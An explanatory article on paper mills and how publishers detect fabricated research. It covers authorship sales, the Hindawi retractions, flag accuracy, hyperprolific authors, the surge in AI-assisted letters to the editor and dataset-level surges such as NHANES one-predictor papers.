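# Output-rate anomalies as a sign of fabricated research, and how AI weakens them

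## Paper mills, anomaly flags and what a flag can show

A paper mill is a business that mass-produces research papers and sells them, or sells places on their author lists. Paper mills have existed for more than a decade, and volunteers, editors and publishers have often exposed them through patterns that honest research seldom produces, such as an author with a new paper every few days, hundreds of papers built on one template, or a circle of authors who cite mostly each other. Each of these is an anomaly, a departure from the baseline of output or behaviour expected if nothing is wrong. Generative AI makes this comparison less reliable because it lets mills vary their papers easily and lets honest researchers write more than the old baselines allow for.

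### What mills sell, and to whom

Paper mills mainly sell authorship. *BuyTheBy* (Richardson, Hong and Abalkina, 2026) collected 18,710 advertisements that seven businesses had posted on the messaging app Telegram or on their own websites. The median asking price was 788 US dollars for first place on an academic article and 420 for fifth. One business, apparently in India, also offered textbook authorship and places as an inventor on patents. Nearly two thirds of the advertisements mentioned Scopus, a database that many institutions use to count a researcher's publications. Four of the seven businesses never named the journal, only its indexing and rough rank, so the buyer in effect pays for an entry in a database.

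Buyers tend to be people whose jobs or degrees depend on their publication count. Health authorities in Beijing, for example, require physicians to publish a fixed number of first-authored articles before they can be promoted (Sabel, Knaack and colleagues, 2025, *Fake publications in biomedical science*). In a survey of medical residents in southwest China, 46.7% admitted to buying or selling papers, writing papers for others, or having others write theirs (cited in Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025, *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient*).

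Berroir (2026) interviewed Yagmur Ozturk for *Si les éditeurs ne font rien, ils seront bientôt débordés*. Ozturk and three colleagues matched offers on WhatsApp and Telegram to the conference proceedings of the IEEE, a large engineering society. They expected about a hundred offers but found nearly 4,000, of which 2,062 had turned into published papers. Of these papers, 93% have Indian co-authors, and 22% have co-authors from a single Indian university that requires publications for a doctorate. The team searched only for offers in English, so the national shares partly reflect the search language.

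According to De Gruyter's *Fighting Paper Mills*, a mill usually submits a manuscript to more than one journal. *Journal of Global Health's GUidelines for Authors on Requesting and DIsclosing changes* (Ursić, Campbell and Rudan, 2026) describes what can happen next. Editors reject most such manuscripts, but some get through because the reviewers were careless. For others, the mill writes the reviews itself, using invented email addresses for reviewers the authors suggested. A mill may also submit to a predatory journal that belongs to the same operation, or have an editor on its side. In 2022, a company in Guangzhou offered Sabel, who edits a biomedical journal, 1,000 dollars per accepted article, multiplied by the journal's impact factor (a measure of how often other papers cite it).

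A paper's author names can be added last. Ursić and his co-editors report a growing number of requests to change the author list, most of them made after acceptance, when no reviewer will look at the paper again.

### Four things that look alike

Fabrication means reporting data, experiments or sources that do not exist. Retraction Watch's *Wiley paused Hindawi special issues amid quality problems* (2023) mentions a well-known case, a paper in a journal published by Hindawi whose error bars were capital Ts.

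A formulaic paper fills a fixed pattern with new variables. For example, someone uses a public health survey to test whether one vitamin is associated with one disease, then repeats the test with another vitamin. The data may be real and the arithmetic correct, but anyone who tests enough pairs will find some that correlate by chance. In *Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (2026), a report from STM, the publishers' trade association, one publisher described a rapid rise in submissions based on one type of public dataset, many of them poor. It had to write a policy for what it called "fast-turn science".

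An AI-assisted paper is one made with a generative model's help. For instance, a surgeon with real patient records might have a chatbot turn rough notes into fluent English. The label doesn't show whether the content is true. Detectors are unreliable even at identifying machine-written text. *Authorship-for-Sale* (Dominy, 2026) mentions one that rated the US Declaration of Independence 98.51% AI-generated.

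When someone buys authorship of a paper, the author list is false, but the research can be genuine. Dominy puts the price of first authorship on a legitimate, already accepted paper at several thousand dollars. In August 2026 the computer scientist Richard Fateman received an unsolicited offer of co-authorship in articles intended for prestigious journals. The sender, Springer Journals Online, is not the publisher Springer, according to Retraction Watch's *A company named Springer that isn’t the publisher is offering authorship* (2026).

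People conflate the four traits because a single paper from a mill can have all of them. But each trait leaves a different trace, so detecting one is only weak evidence of the others. For example, a surge of formulaic papers does not prove that anyone fabricated data.

### Why investigators look across papers

Many mill papers are so poor that an attentive reader can catch them unaided. Ozturk describes generic text, uninformative charts and irrelevant references. Better ones pass review because a reviewer sees a single manuscript and cannot tell whether the experiment took place.

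A batch of fabricated papers is harder to disguise than a single one because mills reuse material to keep costs down. Richardson and colleagues took 2,213 articles that readers had reported for duplicated images on PubPeer, a site for comments on published papers, and linked every two that shared an image. This produced 4,188 links and 20 separate clusters. When two supposedly independent papers show the same image, at least one misreports its experiment, but a reader could not tell this from either paper alone. Nearly every subgroup within the clusters was concentrated in a few years and a few publishers, far more than chance would explain, as one would expect if someone were placing papers in batches. Journals had retracted only 34.1% of the articles.

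People who had thought of paper mills as a nuisance learned the scale of the trade from events at Hindawi, an open-access publisher that Wiley bought in 2021. Hindawi ran many special issues, which are themed collections for which a guest editor recruits authors and oversees review. In *Addressing Paper Mills and a Way Forward for Journal Security*, Flynn (2023), writing as a Wiley executive, explained that people posing as scholars with fabricated credentials had become guest editors and used the role to let papers in. Hindawi was running more than 70 automated checks on manuscripts at the time, but they did not stop the scheme, which worked through the editors.

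The Hindawi case began with a link between papers. Staff started with one special issue and then searched for the same people in the company's other journals, as Retraction Watch's *Hindawi and Wiley to retract over 500 papers* (2022) reports. Output was also a sign. The Cambridge researcher Nick Wise had looked into one Hindawi journal, *Wireless Communications and Mobile Computing*, whose yearly output had grown about tenfold. In Times Higher Education's *Beware ballooning publication rates, says research fraudbuster* (2022), he argued that publishers should treat such growth as a warning. The first 511 retractions came in 2022. By December 2023, Hindawi had retracted over 8,000 articles that year, more than all publishers together in any earlier year, according to Retraction Watch's *Hindawi reveals process for retracting more than 8,000 paper mill articles* (2023). The same article reports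 that Wiley put the lost revenue at 35 to 40 million dollars and dropped the Hindawi name. The two-year total had passed 11,300 by May 2024, when Wiley closed 19 former Hindawi journals, as relayed by UKSG (2024), an association of librarians and publishers. Wiley attributed the closures mainly to other causes, such as low submission rates.

Investigators now measure patterns at several levels:

- **Paper:** wording, images, references, the corresponding author's email address.
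- **Author:** the output rate, meaning papers per year, and how suddenly it changes.
- **Dataset:** how many papers a year draw on one public database, and how similar they are.
- **Network:** who writes with, cites, reviews or edits whom. The co-authors of the IEEE papers, for example, typically came from different countries or institutions and had never worked together on anything else.

Some publishers organise their staff in a similar way. STM's consultants interviewed one that has specialists who check individual submissions and a separate group of auditors who look for networks across journals.

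### What a flag is worth

An anomaly flag marks a paper, person or group that departs from an expected pattern. It is grounds for a check, not a finding of misconduct. How much suspicion it justifies depends on three quantities. Sensitivity, *s*, is the share of fabricated papers that are flagged. Specificity, *c*, is the share of non-fabricated papers that are not flagged. The base rate, *p*, is the share of all papers that are fabricated.

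Out of all papers, then, a fraction *sp* are fabricated and flagged, and a fraction (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*) are flagged by mistake. Dividing the first by the sum of both gives the positive predictive value, the share of flagged papers that really are fabricated:

PPV = *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*))

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 papers are fabricated, and that a flag catches 16 of those and wrongly marks 49 of the other 980. The flag has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and the base rate of fabrication is 2%.

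| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Not fabricated | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Of the 65 flagged papers, 16 are fabricated, about a quarter. Most people guess far higher because they hear "95%" and forget how many sound papers could be flagged by mistake. The same flag would be right 72% of the time in a journal where 14% of papers are fabricated, and 7% of the time in a field where 0.5% are.

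Researchers published 6.3 million articles, reviews and conference papers in 2025, according to STM. If 2% were fabricated, this flag would catch about 101,000 of the fabricated ones and wrongly flag about 309,000 others. Publishers interviewed by STM's consultants called false positives an unsolved problem because staff have to check every one.

A second flag of the same quality on the same paper would raise the probability of fabrication from about 25% to 84%, if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Dominy reports that investigators likewise treat one red flag as no cause for concern and several as reason for scrutiny. Independence is a strong assumption, though. Honest hospital doctors may be more likely than other authors to use a private email address, and then "private address" and "hospital affiliation" are to some extent one flag counted twice.

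### How many papers come from mills

The most common figure, 2%, has at least two meanings. A 2022 report by STM and the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), an advisory body for journals, found that most journals could expect about 2% of *submissions* to be suspect. Where a mill had already got papers accepted, the share was much higher, averaging 14% and reaching 46%, according to Plagiarism Today's *Paper Mills*. The "1 in 7" that Richardson and colleagues quote for some publishers rests partly on the same report, so it is not an independent estimate. Adam Day, who builds detection software, estimated that about 2% of *published* papers resemble mill products. Outside experts thought this reasonable but near the upper limit, according to Plagiarism Today's *Researcher Claims 2% of Published Papers Resemble Paper Mill Works*. Day has kept the method secret, partly to prevent mills from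 learning to evade it.

The share of mill papers among submissions can be higher or lower than the share among publications. Rejection removes mill papers before publication. Repeated submission inflates the share among submissions, because one fake may count at three or four journals.

The field matters as much. Richardson and colleagues compared neighbouring topics in RNA biology and found that journals had retracted about 0.1% of papers on the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9, against a peak of about 4% for papers on microRNAs and cancer. A text classifier marked 9.87% of the cancer literature as resembling mill papers, according to AcademicJobs' *Machine Learning Detects 260,000+ Paper Mill Publications in Cancer Research*. A rate from one of these fields can't be assumed to hold for science as a whole.

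Method probably accounts for the widest gaps, and the work of Sabel and colleagues is a good place to see how. Their first rule flagged any paper whose corresponding author used a private email address and had no international co-author. It marked 33.7% of a sample of neuroscience papers from 2020. They then built a points system: one point each for a private address, a hospital affiliation, an institution with few publications, and a country with 20 or more mill-related retractions, with points off for large institutions and for unusual numbers of co-authors. More than two points raised a flag. Tested on 400 known fakes and 400 presumably sound papers, it had a sensitivity of 94% and a false-alarm rate of 11.5%. It flagged 16.3% of a 2023 sample from biomedicine. Since some of those must be false alarms, they solved for the base rate:

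*p* = (0.163 − 0.115) / (0.94 − 0.115) = 0.058

They estimate that 5.8% of biomedical papers are fake, roughly 107,800 in 2023, and that a flagged paper has a 33.5% chance of being fake.

The correction is the right one to make, but the result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. A rate of 8% instead of 11.5% raises the estimate to 9.7%, and a rate of 15% lowers it to 1.6%. The sound papers in the test came from 2000 and 2010, chosen because mills were rarer then, and the false-alarm rate may have risen since. A simpler rule, private address plus hospital, gave false alarms on 1% of the papers from 2000 and 8% of those from 2010. The points system also counts nationality as evidence, so it flags an honest doctor at a small hospital in China who writes from a private address. These problems suggest that 5.8% is too high. But the test used fakes that had already been caught, and the rule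 may find fewer of the better-hidden ones. If it finds only 60% of those, the estimate rises to 9.9%.

Confirmed cases are far fewer than estimated. Journals retracted 5,671 biomedical papers in 2023, about a nineteenth of the number that Sabel and colleagues estimate. Publishers' joint screening intercepts about 1,000 mill submissions a month, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Unseen’ efforts to catch paper mill outputs bear fruit* (2026), whereas 2% of the papers published in 2025, without counting rejected submissions, would come to more than 10,000 a month. Zimmer (2025), in the *New York Times*, reported a statistical estimate by Richardson's team that mill papers may be 100 times as numerous as the ones it had identified. The team found that the number it had identified was doubling every 1.5 years. Tracing papers back to advertisements avoids most of the guesswork, but mills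 have learned to resist it. Some change an article's text between the advertisement and publication. One Russian business noticed that researchers were watching its website and added 17,763 fake contracts with titles taken from existing papers.

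## Bursts of output by individual authors

Counting a person's papers is much easier than tracing advertisements. Anyone with access to Scopus can see how many papers appeared under a name each year, and most researchers find a very high number suspicious straight away. In 2015 the publications consultant Elizabeth Wager and her colleagues found medical authors with at least 25 papers a year and suggested that such rates may be a sign of inappropriate authorship, as Grens reports in *Some Study Authors “Unfeasibly Prolific”*. Getting from a high rate to fabrication takes a longer argument:

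1. Honest research takes time, so there is a practical ceiling on what one honest person can publish in a year.
2. Fabricating a paper takes less time than doing the research, so fabricators can go above the ceiling.
3. The papers carry the name of the person who fabricated them.
4. An author above the ceiling is therefore more likely than other authors to be a fabricator.

All three premises had known exceptions long before generative AI.

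### Is there a ceiling on honest output?

Ioannidis, Klavans and Boyack (2018), in *The scientists who publish a paper every five days*, made the best-known attempt to find authors above the ceiling. They searched Scopus for anyone who published more than 72 full papers, about one every five days, in any calendar year from 2000 to 2016. They counted articles, conference papers, reviews and substantive comments, but not editorials or letters. More than 9,000 people met this definition of hyperprolific.

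Most of the hyperprolific authors had an innocent explanation. About 86% were physicists, and particle physics collaborations can have more than 1,000 members, all of whom sign every paper as a mark of membership. Ioannidis and colleagues removed the physicists. They also removed 909 records under Chinese or Korean names, because Scopus sometimes merges several people with the same name into one record, which then looks like a single hyperprolific author. After they also removed group names, duplicates and misfiled items, 265 authors remained, about 3% of the original group. They wrote that they had no evidence of anything inappropriate even among these.

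Some of the 265 worked in fields where each paper reports a small amount of work. Three crystallographers had each published more than 600 articles in one journal that specialised in short reports of crystal structures. Others belonged to teams with long author lists. Erasmus University Rotterdam had nine hyperprolific authors, more than any other institution, and seven of them wrote mostly about one study that had followed the health of thousands of older people for nearly 30 years.

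Shared authorship can put a whole team over the threshold without any extra work. Suppose 20 people on such a project each do the work for four papers a year. If everyone signs every paper, each has 80 papers instead of the four they would have by signing only their own, and all 20 are hyperprolific.

Seniority can also lead to a burst of output. In their peak year, some cardiologists published 10 to 80 times as many papers as their annual average between the ages of 35 and 42. The rise often followed an appointment as professor or head of department, and output often fell sharply once a successor took over.

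Ioannidis and colleagues asked the 265 how they managed it, and just under a third replied. Common answers were hard work, large teams, many young researchers to supervise, and very little sleep. A separate survey asked people who had passed the threshold in 2016 about the four conditions that medical journals commonly set for authorship: contributing substantially to the design or data, drafting or critically revising the text, approving the final version, and accepting accountability for the work. Of the 27 who completed it, 19 admitted failing at least one condition in more than a quarter of their papers, and 14 failed the accountability condition that often. These figures are probably too low, since people with more to hide had less reason to answer. But 16 of the 27 said they had contributed more than any other author to at least 25 of their papers that year, or about one every two weeks.

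One person can probably work properly on only so many papers a year. But Scopus records who is listed as an author, and how much work each listed author did varies by field and even by team. A rate of 72 papers a year is therefore much better evidence of loose authorship standards than of invented data.

### Faster ways to a long publication list

Some practices save more time than fabrication does. The quickest is gift authorship, in which a team lists someone who contributed little or nothing, often because that person is senior. In *Do we really need to worry about hyper-prolific authors?*, Ioannidis told Grove (2026) that some hyperprolific authors are likely to be receiving gift authorship, and that some may belong to cartels or take part in fraudulent work.

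Retractions give a rough check on how common fabrication is among the most prolific authors. The record holder in the 2018 study, a materials scientist with 2,566 papers, had retracted seven because they duplicated his own earlier work. Ioannidis and colleagues searched news reports about the next 20 authors and found one with a single retraction. This is weak evidence of innocence, because perhaps nobody has looked closely at the papers, but it gives no sign that fabricators are common in this group.

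Fabrication also saves little effort when the honest work is easy to produce. Pandey (2026), in *The crisis of manufactured scholarship*, recalls an author who published more than 500 letters to the editor in one year, before chatbots were in wide use. A letter usually needs no experiment, so its writer gains little by inventing one. An extreme output rate should be most informative where honest work is slow, as with animal experiments or clinical trials that a small team runs alone.

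### Mills give the credit to other people

A paper mill can produce far more papers than any hyperprolific author, but they are spread across its buyers' publication records. If a mill makes 1,000 papers a year and sells five author places on each, and every buyer takes one place, then 5,000 people each gain one paper and the mill never appears in Scopus as an author. A physician who needs a fixed number of first-authored articles for promotion has no reason to buy dozens, so such buyers look like ordinary doctors who occasionally publish.

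The flag therefore catches people who fabricate or pad for their own benefit but misses most people who buy authorship. The exceptions are buyers who want many papers. Achal Agrawal, who runs the watchdog India Research Watch, told Grove that Indian universities competing in rankings treat hyperprolific authors as celebrities and pay them highly, and that some of these authors gain affiliations with as many as ten institutions in a year. This gives authors a motive to buy in bulk, but Agrawal's account does not show how many do.

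### Rising counts and Clarivate's exclusions

Between 2001 and 2014, the number of hyperprolific authors outside physics grew about 20-fold, while the total number of authors grew 2.5-fold. The number of hyperprolific authors then levelled off before rising again. *Evolving patterns of extreme publishing behavior across science* (Ioannidis, Collins and Baas, 2023) lowered the threshold to more than 60 full papers a year and found 3,191 such authors outside physics between 2000 and 2022. According to The Publication Plan's *Rise in extremely productive authors sparks concern* (2024), the number of extremely productive authors had almost quadrupled since the earlier analysis. ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022, so it cannot explain this growth.

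Grove describes a 2025 preprint from the American University of Beirut that counted authors with more than 40 papers a year. Their number rose from 2,517 in 2019 to 4,189 in 2023, an increase of 66%, while total publications grew by 15%. In the data behind *Prevalence of hyperprolific authors in sports medicine and musculoskeletal health* (2026), one author published 262 articles in a year, or five a week.

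The database company Clarivate publishes a yearly list of Highly Cited Researchers, people with many papers in the top 1% by citations for their field and year. Times Higher Education's *‘Hyperprolific authors’ omitted from highly cited researcher list* (2025) reports that in November 2025 Clarivate excluded 432 potential awards from that year's list because the researchers' output over the previous five years was extreme. The figure is often given as 432 people, but one person can earn awards in more than one field. Most of the exclusions were in China, with the United States second. Exclusions for all reasons came to about 2,400, up from 500 in 2022, according to Retraction Watch's *Math is back as Clarivate boosts integrity markers in Highly Cited Researchers* (2025). Part of the rise came from Clarivate applying to everyone some criteria that it had previously applied by hand to particular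 regions or disciplines.

Clarivate's stated reason, in *Highly Cited Researchers 2026* (2026), is that publishing several papers a week over a long period strains the normal idea of what an author contributes. The company separately ignores papers with more than 30 authors, which keeps the largest physics collaborations out of the calculation.

Several researchers think the worry about hyperprolific authors is exaggerated. Giovanni Abramo, who studied them in several disciplines with Ciriaco Andrea D'Angelo, told Grove that their papers have on average more impact than those of comparable peers. Similarly, Ioannidis, Collins and Baas found that 67% of the extreme authors outside physics stayed in the top 2% on a citation indicator that adjusts for co-authorship. These findings are evidence against the idea that hyperprolific authors mostly publish rubbish. They are weaker evidence that these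 authors earned their authorship, as Abramo concedes, because a department head can receive gift authorship on excellent papers.

Alessandro De Cassai, who has studied hyperprolific authors in intensive care medicine, doubted that they matter much in practice, since they make up only about 0.1% of authors. His point is stronger for science as a whole than for a list of top performers. Clarivate made 7,131 awards in 2025 and withheld 432, about six for every hundred it granted.

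The choice of threshold is a more serious problem. For its 2026 list, Clarivate calculated a separate limit for each field, which led to more awards in clinical medicine. Presumably the earlier filter had excluded some clinicians whose output was not extreme for medicine.

Clarivate also says that when it excludes people for their output, it is calling the volume anomalous, not accusing them of misconduct. This is the right way to describe an anomaly flag, but the consequences go further. Clarivate lists hyperprolific authorship as a signal of possible integrity concerns, and when it excludes people over such concerns, it removes their highly cited papers from later calculations. If it does this to hyperprolific authors, their co-authors also lose credit for those papers, without anyone having checked whether the work is sound.

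### The surge in letters to the editor

The most striking bursts since ChatGPT are in letters to the editor about published papers. In 2025 the physician-scientist Carlos Chaccour and the statistician Matthew Rudd published a paper on malaria control in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Two days later an editor forwarded them a letter that raised "robust objections" and cited some of their own earlier work for claims that work did not support. The letter's last author, a physician in Qatar, had published no letters in 2024 and more than 80 in 2025, in journals covering 58 subjects, according to Science's *Letters to scientific journals surge as ‘prolific debutante’ authors likely use AI* (2025).

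Chaccour, Arrondo and colleagues (2025), in *Robot pen pals*, examined the more than 730,000 letters indexed in the biomedical database PubMed from 2005 to September 2025. Nearly 8,000 authors ranked in the bottom 5% by output in 2005–2022 and in the top 5% in 2023–2025. They made up 3% of the authors active in 2023–2025 but contributed 22% of the letters from those years, nearly 23,000, in 1,930 journals. *The Lancet* published 175 of these letters and the *New England Journal of Medicine* 122.

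Everyone else's share fell, and two measures of concentration, the Gini coefficient and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, rose sharply from 2023. The average author's yearly number of letters rose only from 1.16 to 1.34 over 20 years, and the number of journals publishing letters has been flat since 2022.

The way the team chose the group limits what these figures can show. Selecting people who were at the bottom before 2023 and at the top afterwards guarantees a group whose output rose. Every period has some such people, including doctors who have just started their careers, so the figures need to be compared with earlier periods of the same length to see whether 2023–2025 had more of them. The best evidence that it did is the growth in newcomers who published ten or more letters in the first year they published any. This group was not defined in a way that guarantees growth, yet it grew the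 fastest, and Pandey puts the increase at 376% after generative AI came into wide use.

Most of the 8,000 also wrote far fewer letters than the physician in Qatar. Their 23,000 letters come to about three each over three years. The real average is higher because several of them can sign the same letter, but the typical author in the group probably wrote a handful. Few people write them regularly, so a few letters are enough to reach the top 5%.

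The evidence that AI wrote the letters comes mainly from one person's work. The team judged it too difficult to run the whole collection through a detector, so they tested 81 letters by the physician in Qatar with a program called Pangram. The letters scored an average of 80 on a 100-point scale for the likelihood of AI use. A comparison set of 74 letters from the late 2000s by another prolific writer, chosen at random, averaged zero. The result makes it very likely that the physician used AI, which the physician had declared on 13 of the 81 letters. But these letters prompted the inquiry, so they can't be used to estimate how many of the other writers used AI.

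The timing of the surge is consistent with ChatGPT being a cause, though letter counts have jumped for other reasons before. Chaccour and colleagues attribute a peak in 2013 to a change in how the MEDLINE database indexed letters, and one in 2020 to the pandemic. An indexing change is not a very convincing explanation for the recent growth, because it would presumably raise most authors' counts, whereas a small group produced a disproportionate share of the increase. I expect AI accounts for a large part of the surge, but the data don't show how large.

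AI use does not make a letter false either, and some of the newly prolific writers come from countries where English is not the main language. Letters also seldom contain data that could be fabricated. The malaria letter misrepresented the real papers it cited, which is a serious fault but not fabrication in the strict sense.

Editors who receive such letters mostly complain that they are useless. Seth Leopold, editor of *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research*, told Science that his journal received 43 letters in the first half of 2025, more than in any previous full year, and that a detector flagged 21 of them. Many raised limitations that the original paper had already acknowledged. When a letter looks machine-written, the journal now asks its author to quote the passage in each cited source that supports the claim.

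An author's record can help where text detectors disagree. Morley, Kost and colleagues (2025), in *An Emerging Issue in Journal Publishing*, describe a letter to their own journal. Its authors had declared that they used no generative AI, but three detectors gave it scores from 46% to 100%. The editors then checked the authors' public profiles and found nearly 100 highly critical letters across many unrelated disciplines.

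### Comparing authors with their own past

A sudden increase in one person's output is better evidence of misconduct than a high rate, because it removes most of the innocent explanations. Output depends on field, team size, authorship customs and seniority, so a person may publish more than others for any of these reasons. Comparing their output with their own earlier years cancels the factors that have stayed the same. A particle physicist with 100 papers every year for a decade has an extreme rate but no jump. If a surgeon goes from two papers a year to 40, something has changed, and an investigator can look for it.

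A sudden rise in output may have an innocent explanation. A new head of department can publish ten times as much as before, but the appointment date is easy to check, and most of the extra papers should be about the department's subject. A promotion would not explain 80 letters on 58 subjects. McGill OSS's *Artificial Intelligence Sneaks Into Scientific Publications* mentions another author who published 234 letters in 2024 and none in 2023.

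A small jump in someone's output is weak evidence of fabrication. Someone who averages two letters a year, with each letter independent of the others, will by chance write six or more in about 1.7% of years. Among 100,000 such people, about 1,700 would write six or more in a given year, and only about five would write ten or more. A flag on jumps therefore needs a high threshold, or most of the jumps it catches will be due to chance.

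Pandey proposes flagging anyone who publishes more than ten letters in their first year of writing them and whose letters outnumber their original research papers by more than five to one. He expects this to catch some honest people, including statisticians, specialists in research methods and trainees, so he wants editors to read the flagged letters and dismiss the flag if the author has engaged with the full paper.

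Comparing authors with their own past output also has weaknesses. A fabricator can raise output gradually. An honest researcher's output may jump after they start using a chatbot, since Kusumegi (2025) found that researchers who adopt one go on to post considerably more preprints. New authors have no past output to compare with, which matters most for detecting paper mills, because a customer who buys a first paper goes from zero papers to one, as every honest researcher does.

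## Surges of papers from one dataset

If a paper mill makes a thousand papers from the same public database, each buyer's publication rate may look ordinary, but the number of papers based on that database jumps. Some investigators therefore look for data sources with sudden surges in papers instead of people who publish too much.

Public health datasets suit paper mills. Matt Spick, who teaches data analytics at the University of Surrey, points out in Retraction Watch's *Journal bans drug safety database papers as they flood the literature* (2025) that a mill using an online health survey no longer has to acquire data or copy images. The data are real and free, and there are no duplicated images for readers to report on PubPeer.

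### Forecasting how many papers to expect

Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, applied this idea to 36 health and biomedical datasets. They searched OpenAlex, a free index of research publications, for articles from 2014 to 2025 that named each dataset in the title or abstract. They fitted a forecasting model to the 2014–2022 counts, on the view that chatbots had affected few papers before 2023, and projected it to 2025. The excess is the actual number of papers minus the forecast.

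Statisticians call the model ARIMA, short for autoregressive integrated moving average. "Integrated" means that it works with the change from one year to the next, not with the count itself, so a dataset doesn't look odd merely for growing. "Autoregressive" means that it predicts this year's change partly from last year's change. "Moving average" means that it also adjusts for last year's error, the gap between the change it predicted and the one that happened. If *d*ₜ is the change in the number of papers in year *t*, and *e*ₜ is the error in that year, then

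*d*ₜ = *φd*ₜ₋₁ + *θe*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ₜ

The software picks the values of *φ* and *θ* that best fit the baseline years. For future years it sets the errors to zero, since nobody can know them.

Suppose a dataset had 1,000 papers in 2022, 100 more than in 2021, and the model had predicted a rise of only 80. With *φ* = 0.8 and *θ* = 0.5, the forecast rise for 2023 is 0.8 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 90 papers. Each later rise is 0.8 times the one before, which gives 72 in 2024 and 58 in 2025, so the forecast for 2025 is about 1,220 papers. If 2,400 appear that year, the excess is about 1,180. Because the forecast rises shrink every year, this kind of model can forecast too few papers for a healthy, growing dataset and overstate the excess.

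Spick and colleagues flagged a dataset if its 2025 count was above the 95% interval around the forecast, the range that should contain the count 19 times out of 20 if the old pattern had continued. They also compared the words in titles from 2022 and 2025 to see whether they had become more alike, and checked which countries the last-named authors worked in. As a control, they used the search term "genomics". Genomics produced many unreliable findings years ago and responded with much stricter statistical thresholds.

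### Nine surging datasets

Spick and colleagues excluded four datasets with too few papers and a fifth, the All of Us Research Program, because it had only recently opened its data. Nine of the other 31 exceeded their intervals. Chance alone should put about one dataset in 40 above its interval, which would account for fewer than one of the nine. However, this calculation depends on the intervals being reliable, and each was based on only nine yearly counts.

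The nine datasets together had 23,005 papers in 2025, 3.0 times the 7,655 in 2022. That was 11,577 more than forecast, or about half of the year's papers. The excess doesn't depend much on the forecasting model. The model allowed for 49% growth over the three years, and if the datasets had instead grown by about 40%, as genomics papers did, the excess would be about 12,300.

| Dataset | Contents | Papers in 2025 relative to 2022 | Title word that gained most (% of titles, 2022 to 2025) | Fastest-growing country (papers, 2022 to 2025) |
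|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDC WONDER | US death records and other health statistics | 17.4 | trends (19.7 to 68.8) | Pakistan (1 to 553) |
| TriNetX | Hospitals' electronic patient records | 8.0 | trinetx (4.0 to 22.1) | United States (205 to 1,309) |
| FAERS | Reports of suspected drug side effects | 5.6 | faers (26.0 to 54.8) | China (102 to 843) |
| FinnGen | Genetic and health data from Finland | 5.5 | causal (17.1 to 30.7) | China (76 to 569) |
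| Global Burden of Disease | Estimates of illness and death by country | 3.2 | analysis (20.6 to 41.8) | China (427 to 2,389) |
| CHARLS | Survey of older people in China | 2.9 | charls (9.1 to 29.3) | China (442 to 1,208) |
| NHANES | US health and nutrition survey | 2.4 | nhanes (21.5 to 43.4) | China (856 to 4,043) |
| UK Biobank | Health and genetic data on UK volunteers | 2.3 | risk (28.5 to 32.5) | China (463 to 1,596) |
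| MIMIC | Intensive-care records | 2.3 | mimic-iv (7.9 to 29.1) | China (381 to 1,017) |

In the genomics control, no word's share of titles changed by more than 2.5 percentage points. By that standard, the evidence for formulaic titles is strong for CDC WONDER and weak for UK Biobank, where the largest change was four points. Some of the other changes may have ordinary explanations. MIMIC-IV is the newer version of the MIMIC database, so researchers who switch to it will presumably put its name in their titles. If authors in general have become more likely to name their dataset, a search for the name will find more papers even if researchers aren't writing more. This can't explain a 17-fold rise, but it may inflate the smaller ones.

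The measured shift in authors' countries depends heavily on the period and the index used. An earlier version of *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, posted in July 2025, used PubMed counts up to 2024 and flagged five of 34 datasets. In those five, papers from China had grown 9.5-fold and papers from everywhere else 1.2-fold. With another year of data, a different index and nine flagged datasets, the figures became 4.2-fold and 1.9-fold. One reason is that TriNetX and CDC WONDER, which had their largest acceleration in 2025, grew mainly through authors in the United States and Pakistan. Using a Chinese affiliation as a warning sign would have missed most of the papers from these two datasets and cast suspicion on many honest ones.

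### NHANES and the one-predictor paper

The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) interviews and examines around 10,000 people in the United States in each two-year cycle. Its 2021–2023 release covers more than 700 variables. Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles*, searched for papers that used NHANES to link a single predictor to a single health condition. They found 341, published in 147 journals from January 2014 to 9 October 2024. These papers averaged four a year through 2021, then rose to 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in the part of 2024 covered.

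The surge began before ChatGPT was released at the end of November 2022. Suchak and colleagues' totals imply 11 papers in 2021, so the count tripled in 2022 and then kept growing at roughly the same pace. Free software packages that download and prepare NHANES data were already available, and they probably started the surge together with a type of paper that was easy to copy. Chatbots may well have sustained it by taking over the writing, but the growth rate didn't visibly change when they arrived.

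A typical paper links a factor such as vitamin C in the diet to depression and adjusts for a few others, such as age, sex and smoking. Depression was the most popular condition, with 28 papers on predictors ranging from blood cadmium to poor dental health. Each paper reported a statistically significant link, meaning one that chance would produce less than 5% of the time if there were no real connection. But someone who tests 700 unrelated variables against depression should find about 35 such links by chance, and a reader who sees a paper on one of those links cannot know how many tests were run before it was found.

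Suchak and colleagues therefore treated the 28 findings as if one team had tested them together, and applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which allows for predictors that are related to each other. It works as follows:

1. Rank the 28 p-values from smallest to largest.
2. For rank *k*, calculate the limit 0.05 × *k* / (28 × 3.93), where 3.93 is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/28.
3. Find the highest rank whose p-value is within its limit. That finding and all those ranked before it survive.

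At rank 13 the limit is 0.0059 and the p-value was 0.002, so that finding survived. The next two had p-values of 0.008, just above their limits, so they failed, as did everything after them. Only 13 of the 28 findings survived. Of the 15 that failed, 13 had p-values between 0.02 and 0.05, where results tend to gather when people keep trying analyses until one falls below 0.05.

The count of 13 could be too high or too low. The correction assumed 28 tests, the smallest number possible, and fewer findings might survive with the true number. The method is also strict, so a finding that fails it can still be true. Even a finding that survives doesn't prove much, because depression has many interacting causes that a one-predictor paper cannot separate. For example, depression may make people exercise less.

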